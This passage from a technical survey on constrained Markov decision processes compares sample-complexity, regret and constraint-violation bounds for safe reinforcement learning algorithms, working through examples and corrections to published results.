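All the problems in this family have the same margin $\zeta$ and the same safe branch, so the bound applies even to an algorithm that knows both. A baseline policy known to be safe helps an agent avoid accidents while it learns, but it doesn't reduce the worst-case number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal safe policy.

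### Estimating the margin

The strict version of the algorithm uses the margin $\zeta$ to set $\Delta$ and $U$, but an operator will rarely know $\zeta$. Vaswani and colleagues show that about $SAH^3/\zeta^2$ additional samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of 2. This is $\varepsilon^2/H^2$ times the main bound, so estimating $\zeta$ adds almost nothing to the total.

The figure can be derived from a simple search. Finding the policy with the lowest constraint cost is an ordinary MDP problem, and solving it to accuracy $\alpha$ takes $SAH^3/\alpha^2$ samples and estimates $\zeta$ to within $\alpha$. The search starts with a large $\alpha$ and halves it until the estimate is at least $3\alpha$. Two thirds of the estimate is then a safe lower bound on $\zeta$, and is at least $\zeta/2$. The search ends by the time $\alpha$ falls to $\zeta/4$, and the last round uses most of the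 samples. If $\zeta=0$, the search never ends, which is consistent with the bound for the strict setting growing without limit as $\zeta$ shrinks.

### Several budgets

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm to $m$ budgets, with one multiplier for each. The table compares its bounds with earlier ones for a generative model. All entries use total values between 0 and $H$.

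| Result | Budgets | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | $m$ | $S^2AH^3\log m/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Bai and colleagues | $m$ | $mSAH^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | $mSAH^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Vaswani and colleagues | 1 | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Buckley and colleagues | $m$ | $mSAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $m^3SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

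The bound in the first row holds only for $\varepsilon$ below about $0.22\sqrt{H/S}$. With 10,000 states and $H=100$, that limit is 0.022, while rewards can reach 100. Bai and colleagues state their bound for values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Vaswani and colleagues converted it, which gives the power $H^6$, and they add that the original bound also depends on other problem-dependent quantities that may be large.

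The relaxed bound has a factor of $m$ because the number of grid points grows exponentially in $m$ and the bound depends on its logarithm. Buckley and colleagues think a logarithmic dependence on $m$ may be possible, as in the first row. They also suspect that the $m^3$ in the strict bound is too high, and attribute the extra $m^2$ to the size of the grid. The reward loss in their proof explains the $m^2$ more directly. They allow each of the $m$ multipliers to be as large as about $2H/\zeta$, so tightening all the budgets by $\Delta$ can lose about $m$ times as much reward as tightening one. $\Delta$ must then be $m$ times smaller, which takes $m^2$ times as many samples.

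But the multipliers cannot all be that large at once, because their sum is at most $H/\zeta$ by the duality argument in section two. Tightening every budget by $\Delta$ therefore lowers the optimal reward by at most about $H\Delta/\zeta$, regardless of the number of budgets. Using this in the proof would probably reduce the factor in the strict bound from $m^3$ to $m$, or from 125 to 5 for five budgets. Buckley and colleagues give no lower bound that depends on $m$, so the correct power of $m$ is unknown.

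### Average reward

In average-reward problems, $1/(1-\gamma)$ no longer measures how far ahead the agent must look. Two other quantities take its place. The bias of a state is the extra total reward or cost that a run collects by starting there, compared with its long-run average, and the bias span $\kappa$ is the largest difference in bias between two states. The transient time $B$ is the expected number of steps before the process settles into states that it will keep returning to. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, proved upper bounds of about

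$$\frac{SA(B+\kappa)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (relaxed)},\qquad\frac{SA(B+\kappa)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ (strict)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ are per-step quantities. These are the per-step discounted bounds with $B+\kappa$ in place of $H$.

Wei and colleagues' algorithm solves a discounted CMDP whose horizon is long enough for the discounted values, measured per step, to be close to the long-run averages. For strict feasibility, this horizon is about $128(B+\kappa)/(\varepsilon\zeta)$. Substituting it into the discounted bound would give $SA(B+\kappa)/(\varepsilon^3\zeta^3)$, which is worse by a factor of $1/(\varepsilon\zeta)$. To remove this factor, they assume that for every deterministic policy, the randomness that accumulates over a run scales with $B+\kappa$ instead of the discounted horizon.

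The algorithm returns a mixture of stationary deterministic policies and is compared with the best such mixture. This avoids a difficulty from section two, where no stationary policy for the machine with a fast and a slow mode could earn the optimal 0.55 per step. A mixture that stays in fast mode forever with probability 1/4, and in slow mode forever otherwise, does earn 0.55.

Wei and colleagues also prove two lower bounds for strict feasibility. For weakly communicating processes, any algorithm needs about $SA\kappa/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples in the worst case. The other bound, $SAB/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, applies only to algorithms that draw equally many samples from every state-action pair. Together, the two lower bounds match the upper bound for algorithms that sample this way, but an algorithm that chooses its samples adaptively might still reduce the $B$ term.

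The operator must supply bounds on $B$ and $\kappa$ that hold for every deterministic policy and, for strict feasibility, a lower bound on $\zeta$. The unconstrained problem requires less. For weakly communicating MDPs without constraints, Zurek and Chen showed in 2024 that $SA\kappa^*/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough, where $\kappa^*$ is the bias span of only the optimal policy. A poor policy that wanders for a long time can have a much larger span, so even relaxed feasibility may require more samples than the unconstrained problem.

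### Learning from episodes

A robot or a clinic has no simulator it can set to any state. Liu and colleagues study this setting, where an agent plays episodes of $H$ steps from a fixed start and transition probabilities may differ from step to step. They prove that about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for relaxed feasibility and about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility.

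The algorithm keeps the grid of multipliers and the primal-dual loop, and before each episode it runs the loop on the current estimated model. To make the agent explore, it adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their cost. It updates the estimate for a state, action and step only when the number of visits there has doubled, so the model changes rarely. After $K$ episodes it returns the mixture of all the policies it played.

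The grid of multipliers is needed here for much the same reason as before. Planning in an ordinary MDP works backwards, so the estimated value at step $h+1$ depends only on data about steps after $h$ and is independent of the estimated transitions at step $h$. A budget on the whole episode breaks this independence, because the policy at every step then depends on all the data. Fixing the multiplier restores it by making planning an ordinary backward pass, and because the grid is finite, the proof can treat each multiplier in turn.

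The bonuses make the agent underestimate costs, so it exceeds the budget while it learns. The total underestimate over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, or $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$ per episode. For strict feasibility, the algorithm plans for the budget $b-\Delta$ with $\Delta=\varepsilon\zeta/(2H)$. The average underestimate falls below $\Delta$ once $K$ is about $SAH^3/\Delta^2$, which is the strict bound above.

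Like the mixtures in the previous section, this one meets the budget only on average. It also includes policies from the earliest episodes, when the agent knew almost nothing, and an operator who deploys the mixture will occasionally run one of them. Liu and colleagues bound only the net violation during learning.

Liu and colleagues say that both bounds match known lower bounds. For relaxed feasibility this is correct, because the lower bound they cite for ordinary MDPs also counts episodes and also allows the transitions to change with the step. For strict feasibility they cite the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, replace $1/(1-\gamma)$ by $H$, and get the same expression as their upper bound. They argue that a simulator can imitate episodes, so an agent that plays episodes cannot need less data than one with a simulator. The argument is sound, but the lower bound counts single transitions,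 and an episode contains $H$ of them. An agent that plays $K$ episodes uses $KH$ transitions, so the lower bound only implies

$$K\gtrsim\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

which is a factor of $H$ below the upper bound. For $H=100$ the proven bounds are a hundredfold apart.

The upper bound may well be tight for episodic problems whose transitions change from step to step. Such a problem has $H$ sets of transition probabilities to learn, while the discounted lower bound uses one set for all steps. The same extra factor of $H$ appears in ordinary MDPs, where the bound is $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ transitions in the discounted problem and $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, in the episodic one. A construction that hides the special action at one of the $H$ steps would probably close the gap, but Liu and colleagues don't give one. If the transitions are the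 same at every step, an algorithm that pools its data across steps might need only $SAH^4/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes. Their algorithm estimates the transitions at each step separately, so it cannot benefit from this.

The agent must know the rewards and costs in advance, though Liu and colleagues say the results extend easily to unknown ones. The algorithm doesn't need to know $\zeta$ for relaxed feasibility. For strict feasibility, it takes $\zeta$ as an input and uses it to set $\Delta$ and the range of the multipliers. Their discussion of earlier work also mentions a known safe policy with a known cost, but the algorithm and the theorems use only $\zeta$. An operator with a baseline policy of margin $d$ could use $d$ instead, but this would replace $H^2/\zeta^2$ with the larger factor $H^2/d^2$.

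The agent could presumably also estimate $\zeta$ by first learning the policy with the lowest constraint cost, as in the search described earlier. This would take about $SAH^3/\zeta^2$ episodes, which is few compared with the main bound, but the agent could exceed the budget during those episodes.

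## Regret and constraint violation in online learning

The sample bounds of the previous section apply to the policy that an algorithm returns. Regret and constraint violation also account for the policies an agent tries while learning, by adding up the reward it loses and the amount by which it breaks the constraints. The results below assume finitely many states and actions, random rewards and costs with fixed means, and unknown transition probabilities. With one exception, the agent knows no safe policy in advance, so it cannot avoid violations altogether, and the aim is for the total violation to grow more slowly than the number of episodes $K$.

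### Optimistic linear programs

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for this setting, all of which use optimistic estimates of the unknown quantities. The first, OptCMDP, keeps an average and a confidence interval for every reward, cost and transition probability. Before each episode, it takes the upper end of each reward interval and the lower end of each cost interval, then finds the policy and the transition model within the intervals that together give the highest reward within the budget. This is a linear program whose variables are the probabilities of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and moving to $s'$. With high probability the true model lies inside the intervals, so the optimal policy $\pi^*$ paired with that model is feasible and the program has a solution.

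Write $\tilde V_r^k$ and $\tilde V_c^k$ for the reward and cost that the program predicts for its policy $\pi_k$. Since $\pi^*$ was available to the program, $\tilde V_r^k\ge V_r^*$, and since $\pi_k$ satisfies the program, $\tilde V_c^k\le b$. Hence

$$V_r^*-V_r^{\pi_k}\le\tilde V_r^k-V_r^{\pi_k},\qquad V_c^{\pi_k}-b\le V_c^{\pi_k}-\tilde V_c^k .$$

Both right-hand sides are estimation errors, and the interval widths along the path of $\pi_k$ bound them. The widths are nonnegative, so the same bound holds for the positive parts of the left-hand sides, and negative values in one episode cannot cancel positive values in another.

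The last step is to add up the confidence widths. After $n$ visits to an action in a state at a given step, uncertainty about its transitions can shift the value by about $H\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the largest number of possible next states. The $KH$ visits are spread over $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, so the $1/\sqrt n$ terms sum to at most $2H\sqrt{SAK}$, and the total is of order $H^2\sqrt{SNAK}$. Efroni and colleagues state the bound as $\sqrt{SNH^4K}$, without the number of actions. That cannot be right, because a problem with one state and one step is a bandit with $A$ actions, where regret of order $\sqrt{AK}$ is unavoidable. The omission does not affect the growth with $\sqrt K$.

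The linear program has about $S^2AH$ variables, which is ten million for 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, and the agent solves a new one before every episode. The second algorithm, OptCMDP-bonus, plans in the estimated model, but raises the reward and lowers the cost of rarely tried actions by a bonus. This cuts the program to $SAH$ variables, or 100,000 in the example. The leading term of its bound is the same, but the term that does not grow with $K$ is much larger, because the bonuses can push estimated values far outside the range of real values. An ordinary MDP algorithm would clip the estimates to that range at each step of backward induction, but Efroni and colleagues found no way to do this inside a linear program.

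### What cancellation hides

The other two algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier instead of linear programs. Before each episode, OptDual-CMDP solves an ordinary MDP in which the multiplier weights the cost, and then it updates the multiplier. OptPrimalDual-CMDP takes a single policy step instead of solving the MDP. Both need Slater's condition and have regret and violation of order $\sqrt K$. However, the bounds cover only net violation, where slack in some episodes can offset violations in others, and net regret, where higher reward from episodes that violate the constraint can offset low reward in others.

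OptPrimalDual-CMDP caps the multiplier at the ratio $(V_r^*-V_r^{\bar\pi})/\zeta$ from section two, where $\bar\pi$ is the safest policy. In the fast/slow example this ratio equals $\lambda^*=0.6$, so the penalty never grows large enough to correct a policy that plays fast too often. The cap has to be strictly larger than $\lambda^*$, as in the basic loop of section three, and doubling the ratio is enough.

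In the fast/slow example, a learner could settle into the cycle of section three, with one "always fast" episode followed by three "always slow" ones. After 1,000 episodes, regret and net violation are both zero because the 750 slow episodes have offset the 250 fast ones, while positive violation is 187.5 and grows by 18.75 with every further hundred episodes.

An optimistic linear program has much smaller positive violation on the same problem. Suppose slow is known to have zero cost, and the interval for the cost of fast has width $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ trials. The program plays fast too often by about $0.5/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$, and its positive violation is about 32 after 1,000 episodes. After 100,000 episodes it is about 317, compared with 18,750 for the cycling learner.

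In this example, OptDual-CMDP cannot keep both positive violation and strong regret (the sum of the positive reward gaps) sublinear in $K$, so a better analysis would not help. It computes each policy by backward induction for a fixed Lagrange multiplier, which makes the policy deterministic. Every deterministic policy here either exceeds the budget by 0.75 or earns 0.15 less than the optimum, so every episode adds to violation or to regret. OptPrimalDual-CMDP does use randomised policies, but its iterates circle the solution for the reasons given in section three. Efroni and colleagues left open whether any Lagrangian method could control strong regret and positive violation.

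### Two ways to stop the oscillation

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a partial answer using the augmented Lagrangian of section three, whose maximiser can be a randomised policy. Regret and constraint violation are then both of order $\sqrt K$, even when only their positive terms are summed. However, the agent must know a strictly safe policy and its margin $d$.

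The agent first plays the safe policy until its estimates are accurate enough that this policy is strictly safe in every model the optimiser might later pick. The proof requires this to bound the multipliers. This phase takes on the order of $NSAH^4/d^2$ episodes. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $d=1$, that is 20 million episodes before constants and logarithms if any state can follow any other ($N=20$). Each later episode requires solving a convex problem through a series of ordinary MDPs, so the method loses much of the speed that makes Lagrangian algorithms attractive.

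*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a safe policy while keeping updates that take little computation. It uses the regularised updates of section three, with weight $\tau$ on the entropy and quadratic terms. Each update shrinks the distance from the policy and the multiplier to the regularised solution by a constant factor, up to errors from the step size and the estimated model. Because the individual policies approach this solution, errors in different episodes no longer need to cancel.

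Their bound for strong regret and positive violation is of order $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$. The exponent arises because the cap $U$ on the multipliers affects two errors in opposite ways. To bound each constraint separately when there are several, the proof lets $U$ grow, which leaves an error of order $1/U$. But the quadratic term pulls the multiplier towards zero, and this bias can reach $\tau U$. With $\tau=K^{-1/7}$ and $U$ proportional to $K^{1/14}$, both errors are of order $K^{-1/14}$ per episode, and so is the distance to the regularised solution. Halving the bound on the average violation therefore takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a $\sqrt K$ bound.

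Even this weak bound limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount, which a net bound cannot do. If positive violation is at most $V$, then at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the share of such episodes goes to zero as $K$ grows. The cycling learner, however, exceeds the budget by 0.75 in a quarter of its episodes no matter how large $K$ gets.

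Müller and colleagues compared the regularised algorithm with Efroni and colleagues' primal-dual method on a small random problem with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint. They had to construct the conflict between reward and cost, because two independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal and the constraint would have been easy to satisfy. The unregularised method violated the constraint throughout, while the regularised method's oscillations died down. A larger step size made the unregularised method oscillate faster but did not change the size of the swings. The unregularised method did better on net regret and net violation, so a benchmark that used only those measures would favour the unsafe learner. The regularised algorithm also did better than its theorem suggests, and Müller and colleagues consider the theorem's parameter settings too pessimistic.

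### A multiplier without memory

In the basic loop, the multiplier accumulates past violations, so it is still high when the policy has become safe and still low when the policy has become unsafe. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a multiplier that takes only two values. Before each policy update, the algorithm computes an optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost and sets the multiplier to 0 if the estimate is within the budget and to $(H+1)/\zeta$ otherwise. In the fast/slow example, the second value is 8, so fast is worth 1 while the policy is safe and $-7$ as soon as it overspends. The probability of playing fast therefore stays near 0.25 if the policy changes in small steps.

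The proof is short when the model is known. Suppose $\pi_k$ exceeds the budget by $x>0$. By the duality argument of section two it earns at most $V_r^*+(H/\zeta)x$. After the penalty, its value is at most

$$V_r^*+\frac{H}{\zeta}x-\frac{H+1}{\zeta}x=V_r^*-\frac{x}{\zeta}.$$

A safe policy incurs no penalty and has reward value at most $V_r^*$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies the constraint, so its penalised value is at least $V_r^*$ in every episode. The shortfall in penalised value of $\pi_k$ relative to $\pi^*$ is therefore never negative, and it is at least as large as both the reward gap and the constraint violation divided by $\zeta$. A bound on the sum of these shortfalls also bounds the total constraint violation and the total positive part of the reward gap.

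To bound the sum, Stradi and colleagues update the policy with an existing algorithm for MDPs whose rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, because the penalised reward jumps whenever the multiplier does. The algorithm works state by state and solves no linear program. Its regret grows as $\sqrt K$ times the range of the penalised rewards, which is proportional to $1/\zeta$, so strong regret also has the factor $1/\zeta$. Multiplying the shortfall by $\zeta$ gives the violation and cancels this factor, so the bound on positive violation does not depend on the Slater margin. When the model is unknown, errors in the estimated costs add terms that also sum to order $\sqrt K$.

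In the notation used here, the violation bound is about $mH^4S\sqrt{AK}$ for $m$ budgets, and the regret bound is $1/\zeta$ times that. The corrected bound for the linear programs is at most $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, so the bound for policy optimisation is larger by a factor of $mH^2$, or 10,000 for one budget and $H=100$. The rate in $K$ is the best possible, but with a long horizon the bound can be vacuous until $K$ is large. The algorithm also takes $\zeta$ as an input. Too low an estimate makes the penalty larger than necessary and increases the regret, while too high an estimate may leave the penalty too small to prevent overspending.

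### A shrinking safety margin

Tightening the budget by a fixed amount removes the violation of an average policy (Section 3). This also works during learning for net violation, because the total safety margin only has to cover the total error across episodes. For positive violation, the margin must cover the error in each episode.

Zuo, Wang and He's *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* introduces FlexDOME, an algorithm that takes the regularised updates of the 2024 method and plans for the budget $b-\Delta_k$ in episode $k$. Both the margin $\Delta_k$ and the regularisation weight decrease roughly as $k^{-1/6}$. The slowest-decaying error in the proof sets the margin's rate. The effect of the starting point fades as $k^{-1/2}$ and the error from finite step sizes as $k^{-1/3}$. The error from the estimated model starts at order $k^{-1/2}$, but weak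 regularisation amplifies it by $k^{1/6}$, to order $k^{-1/3}$. This controls a squared distance, so the distance itself is of order $k^{-1/6}$. The bias of the regularisation is also of order $k^{-1/6}$.

A margin of the same order with a large enough constant covers all of these errors, and from some episode on the policies do not violate the constraint, so total positive violation is constant up to logarithms. The margin reduces reward, because planning for a smaller budget loses up to $H\Delta_k/\zeta$ in episode $k$, and these losses add up to order $K^{5/6}$. The guarantee applies to the policy the agent is running, so an operator can stop at a late episode and keep the last policy.

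The constant is very large because the proof counts the maximum violation, $H$, in every episode until the margin falls below $\zeta/2$. The theorem's margin is at least $3.6\sqrt{H^3C}\,k^{-1/6}$, where $C$ grows with the size of the problem. For $H=10$, $\zeta=1$ and $C$ as small as 1, it falls below $\zeta/2$ only after more than $10^{14}$ episodes. Zuo and colleagues' expression for this number omits $\zeta$, but their formula for the margin implies that the number grows as $1/\zeta^6$. Before that many episodes, a bound of order $\sqrt K$, such as Stradi and colleagues', guarantees less violation as well as less regret.

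The experiments used 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, with the margin multiplied by $10^{-5}$. Unscaled, the margin would have started above 40 in a problem where the total cost of an episode is at most 5. With the scaled margin, the algorithm's violation stayed close to zero while that of the competing methods kept growing, but its regret was slightly higher than that of the best competitor. These results support the design but not the theorem's constants, because the proof doesn't cover margins that small.

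### Zero violation without a model

All these algorithms estimate transition probabilities, which takes a table of $S^2AH$ numbers. Triple-Q, by Honghao Wei, Xin Liu and Lei Ying, is model-free and instead stores estimated action values, with $SAH$ entries each for reward and cost. It also keeps a virtual queue, a running total that grows when the estimated cost exceeds a slightly tightened budget and shrinks otherwise. The queue acts as the multiplier, so the agent takes the action with the highest reward value minus queue-weighted cost value. The agent updates the queue only after long blocks of episodes, so that the value estimates have time to adjust to its current length.

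Wei, Liu and Ying prove that Triple-Q has regret of order $K^{4/5}/\zeta$ and zero net constraint violation once $K$ is large enough. Tightening the constraint builds up a surplus that grows with $K$ and eventually outweighs the learning errors, but a surplus in some episodes can cancel violations in others. Triple-Q picks the action it estimates to be best at every step, so its policy in each episode is deterministic and the argument against OptDual-CMDP applies to it too. In the fast/slow example, it must either violate the constraint by 0.75 in a constant share of the episodes or give up reward in nearly all of them.

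The table compares the rates up to logarithms. In the rows marked "net", regret also allows cancellation.

| Method | Regret | Violation | Kind of violation | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic linear programs | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | Positive | A feasible policy exists |
| OptDual, OptPrimalDual | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | Net | $\zeta>0$ |
| Triple-Q | $K^{4/5}$ | Zero for large $K$ | Net | $\zeta>0$ |
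| Augmented Lagrangian | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | Positive | Known safe policy and margin |
| Regularised primal-dual | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | Positive | $\zeta>0$ |
| Two-valued multiplier | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | Positive | Known $\zeta>0$ |
| Shrinking margin | $K^{5/6}$ | Near-constant | Positive | Known $\zeta>0$ |

### Without Slater's condition

If no policy can do better than meet the budget exactly, so that $\zeta=0$, the first row of the table still holds, because the linear programs use no multiplier and their bounds do not contain $\zeta$. An operator who can solve these programs therefore gets the same rate as when $\zeta>0$.

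The other methods lose their guarantees. Those that use a multiplier need an upper bound on it, and without slack the horizon does not give one. In the example from section two where the fast action costs only 0.001 and the budget is zero, the smallest optimal multiplier is 600. A learner with a lower cap eventually chooses the fast action nearly all the time, so its violation is small in each episode but grows in proportion to $K$. Letting the cap grow slowly with $K$ helps in principle, but a cap of $K^{1/14}$ takes nearly $10^{39}$ episodes to reach 600. Methods that tighten the budget fail because no policy satisfies the tightened constraint.

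### One uninterrupted run

In the average-reward setting, regret and violation add up over a single run of $T$ steps, and the agent must recover from its own mistakes. For weakly communicating processes, earlier algorithms either were computationally inefficient or did not reach the best rate. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, a 2022 linear-programming method by Chen, Jain and Luo achieved regret and violation of order $T^{2/3}$. Their second method reached $\sqrt T$, but it has to solve a non-convex problem for which no efficient algorithm is known.

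Primal-dual methods have trouble in average-reward problems because every change of the multiplier changes the rewards, while the best algorithms for the unconstrained case rely on values that change little from one plan to the next. The September 2026 paper, by Yu, Bae and Lee, avoids these changes by moving the constraint into the state. The agent keeps a running total $z$ of cost minus budget and treats the pair $(s,z)$ as its state. The reward for a step is the original reward minus the increase in a potential $\Phi(z)$, which is zero for $z\le 0$, quadratic up to $z=\sqrt T$ and linear beyond that. The slope of $\Phi$ acts as the multiplier on cost. It rises with the accumulated excess cost, but never above $2/\zeta$, and the reward function on the enlarged state space stays fixed.

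The increases in $\Phi$ telescope, so over the whole run the agent collects its original reward minus the final value of $\Phi(z)$. Standard optimistic planning on the enlarged problem bounds the regret plus this final potential by order $\sqrt T$. The potential is never negative, so the regret is also at most of order $\sqrt T$. A learner that exceeds its budget can have negative regret, which could offset a large potential, so bounding the violation takes one more step. Strong duality limits how negative the regret can be, since exceeding the budget increases reward at a rate of at most $1/\zeta$. The potential eventually rises at twice that rate, so the final total $z$ is also of order $\sqrt T$.

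This is the first polynomial-time algorithm with the $\sqrt T$ rate for weakly communicating tabular problems. Its planning takes on the order of $S^2AT^{5/2}$ operations, or $10^{15}S^2A$ for a run of a million steps. The agent must know the rewards and costs, the margin $\zeta$, and how much the long-run values of an optimal policy vary between states. The theorem also assumes that some stationary policy is optimal. This excludes the machine with a fast and a slow mode from section two, where stationary policies approach the optimum without reaching it.

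The bound limits only net violation, since the potential imposes no penalty while the total $z$ is below zero. With a budget of 0.25 per step, an agent that has run in slow mode for 1,000 steps is 250 under budget and could then run in fast mode for 333 steps without penalty.

Yu, Bae and Lee tested their algorithm on a small chain-shaped problem for 32,000 steps, averaging over 10 trials. Its regret and constraint violation grew more slowly than the number of steps and were lower than those of an earlier primal-dual method. The two other learning algorithms they tried had violations that grew linearly, and one of them had negative regret. When they varied the size of the exploration bonus, their algorithm kept both regret and violation sublinear at every scale up to the standard one, while each competitor failed to keep one of them sublinear at some scale. All of these results come from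 one family of problems, which they adapted from the study that introduced the primal-dual method.

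## Zero violation in every episode and the cost of a small safety margin

Most algorithms in the previous section start without a safe policy, and any of them may exceed the budget in its first episode. No algorithm that starts this way can rule this out. Suppose we remove the labels from the fast/slow example, so the agent knows that one action costs 1 and the other costs nothing, but not which is which. A policy that plays the first action with probability $p$ costs either $p$ or $1-p$, and no $p$ keeps both below the budget of 0.25, so the agent's first policy is unsafe in at least one of the two cases. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and co-authors that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can combine safety in every episode with sublinear regret, even in problems with a single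 state.

The usual assumption is the baseline policy $\pi_0$ from section one, with its known margin $d$. Stradi and colleagues consider this realistic because many systems have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. The margin has to be positive because, if the baseline already used the whole budget, replacing it with an untested policy even once in a thousand episodes could push the expected cost over the limit. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019), which treats one-step problems with rewards linear in the action, also requires a positive margin for this reason.

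A safe starting point does not always allow the agent to learn. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) considers the case where even perfect knowledge of the initial safe actions would not prove any other action safe. An agent that must stay safe can then never leave the initial set, and its regret grows linearly. CMDPs avoid this problem because an episode costs at most $H$ and the budget applies to the expected cost. The agent can therefore run a policy it knows nothing about, as long as it does so with small enough probability.

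### Mixing an untested policy with the baseline

Suppose the agent would like to run a policy $\hat\pi$, and let $w\le H$ be an upper confidence bound on its expected cost. If $w\le b$, the agent runs $\hat\pi$. Otherwise it tosses a biased coin at the start of the episode and follows the baseline throughout with probability

$$\theta=\frac{w-b}{w-b+d},$$

and $\hat\pi$ with probability $1-\theta$. The expected cost is then at most $\theta(b-d)+(1-\theta)w=b$. With several budgets, the agent computes $\theta$ for each and uses the largest. The coin toss needs no model of the process, whereas averaging the two occupancy measures into one stationary policy would require the transition probabilities.

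In the fast/slow example, let the baseline be "always slow", with a known cost of 0 and so $d=0.25$. In the first episode the agent knows nothing about other policies, so $w=1$ and

$$\theta=\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25}=0.75 .$$

The agent runs the baseline with probability 0.75 and an untested policy with probability 0.25. If the baseline is the cautious policy that plays fast 15% of the time, then $d=0.10$ and $\theta$ rises to about 0.88. The probability of running $\hat\pi$ is always at least $d/H$, so the agent gets some new information starting with the first episode.

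Later the agent has a confidence interval for the cost of each action. It uses the lower end of each interval to choose $\hat\pi$ and the upper end to compute $w$. Suppose it knows that fast costs between 0.9 and 1. If fast costs 0.9, the best policy within the budget plays fast with probability $0.25/0.9\approx0.278$. If fast costs 1, this policy costs 0.278, which is over the budget of 0.25. The agent therefore gives the baseline "always slow" a weight of $\theta=0.1$, which lowers the overall probability of fast to 0.25. This is optimal if fast really costs 1. If it costs 0.9, the agent loses about 0.017 in reward per episode until the interval narrows.

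Choosing optimistically keeps the true best policy $\pi^*$ among the candidates, and evaluating pessimistically keeps the mixture safe. Unknown transitions add a second source of error to $w$. Stradi and colleagues account for this error by computing, for each state-action pair, the highest probability that $\hat\pi$ visits it under any transition model that fits the data.

"Zero violation" here means that the expected cost, calculated before the coin toss, stays within the budget. In the first episode of the example, one run in four follows an untested policy that may cost four times the budget. In that case, an operator who judged each episode by the selected policy would see a violation. Limits on the cost of individual actions require different methods.

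### Stochastic rewards

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced OptPess-LP, the first algorithm with $\sqrt K$ regret and zero violation when transitions, rewards and costs are all unknown. The agent runs only the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below $b-d/2$. From then on, it solves a linear program with raised rewards and costs before each episode and runs the solution, without choosing randomly between it and the baseline.

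During the initial phase, the agent learns only about the states and actions that the baseline visits. This is enough to make the program feasible, which is the aim of the phase. Once the baseline meets the pessimistic budget with some slack, policies close to it do too, and the agent can gradually explore beyond the baseline.

Raising the costs creates a difficulty that the optimistic programs of the previous section did not have. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ may now appear to exceed the budget, in which case the program cannot choose it. The proof returns to mixing, using an argument that also appears in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020). Let $b+e$ be the pessimistic cost of $\pi^*$, and mix $\pi^*$ with the baseline just enough to meet the budget. Ignoring the small error in the baseline's own cost, this takes $\theta=e/(e+d)$. The program could have chosen this mixture,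 so the value of its solution is at least as high. Suppose the raised rewards add $He/d$ to the value of $\pi^*$. The mixture then has an optimistic value of at least

$$(1-\theta)\Big(V_r^*+\frac{He}{d}\Big)=(1-\theta)V_r^*+\theta H\ \ge\ V_r^* ,$$

because $(1-\theta)e=\theta d$. The program's solution therefore looks at least as good as $\pi^*$ truly is, and the regret is at most the total overestimate. The reward bonus has to be $H/d$ times the uncertainty about cost, and this factor carries over to the regret.

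OptPess-LP has regret of order $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/d$, plus a term that does not grow with $K$. With 20 states, 10 steps and $d=1$, its reward bonus is 8,241 times the confidence width, so it exceeds the largest possible reward of 1 until the agent has tried an action more than two billion times.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) lets the program also choose the most favourable transition model within the confidence set. This extra optimism encourages exploration and removes a factor of $\sqrt S$ from the regret, but the program has $S^2AH$ variables instead of $SAH$. The paper compares DOPE with OptPess-LP on a simulated media stream, where a device has to avoid an empty buffer while using a fast connection for at most half the time on average. Both algorithms started from the best policy for a budget one fifth as large. Neither violated the constraint, but OptPess-LP explored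 so little that its regret was still growing linearly when DOPE's had begun to level off. Starting from less cautious policies reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

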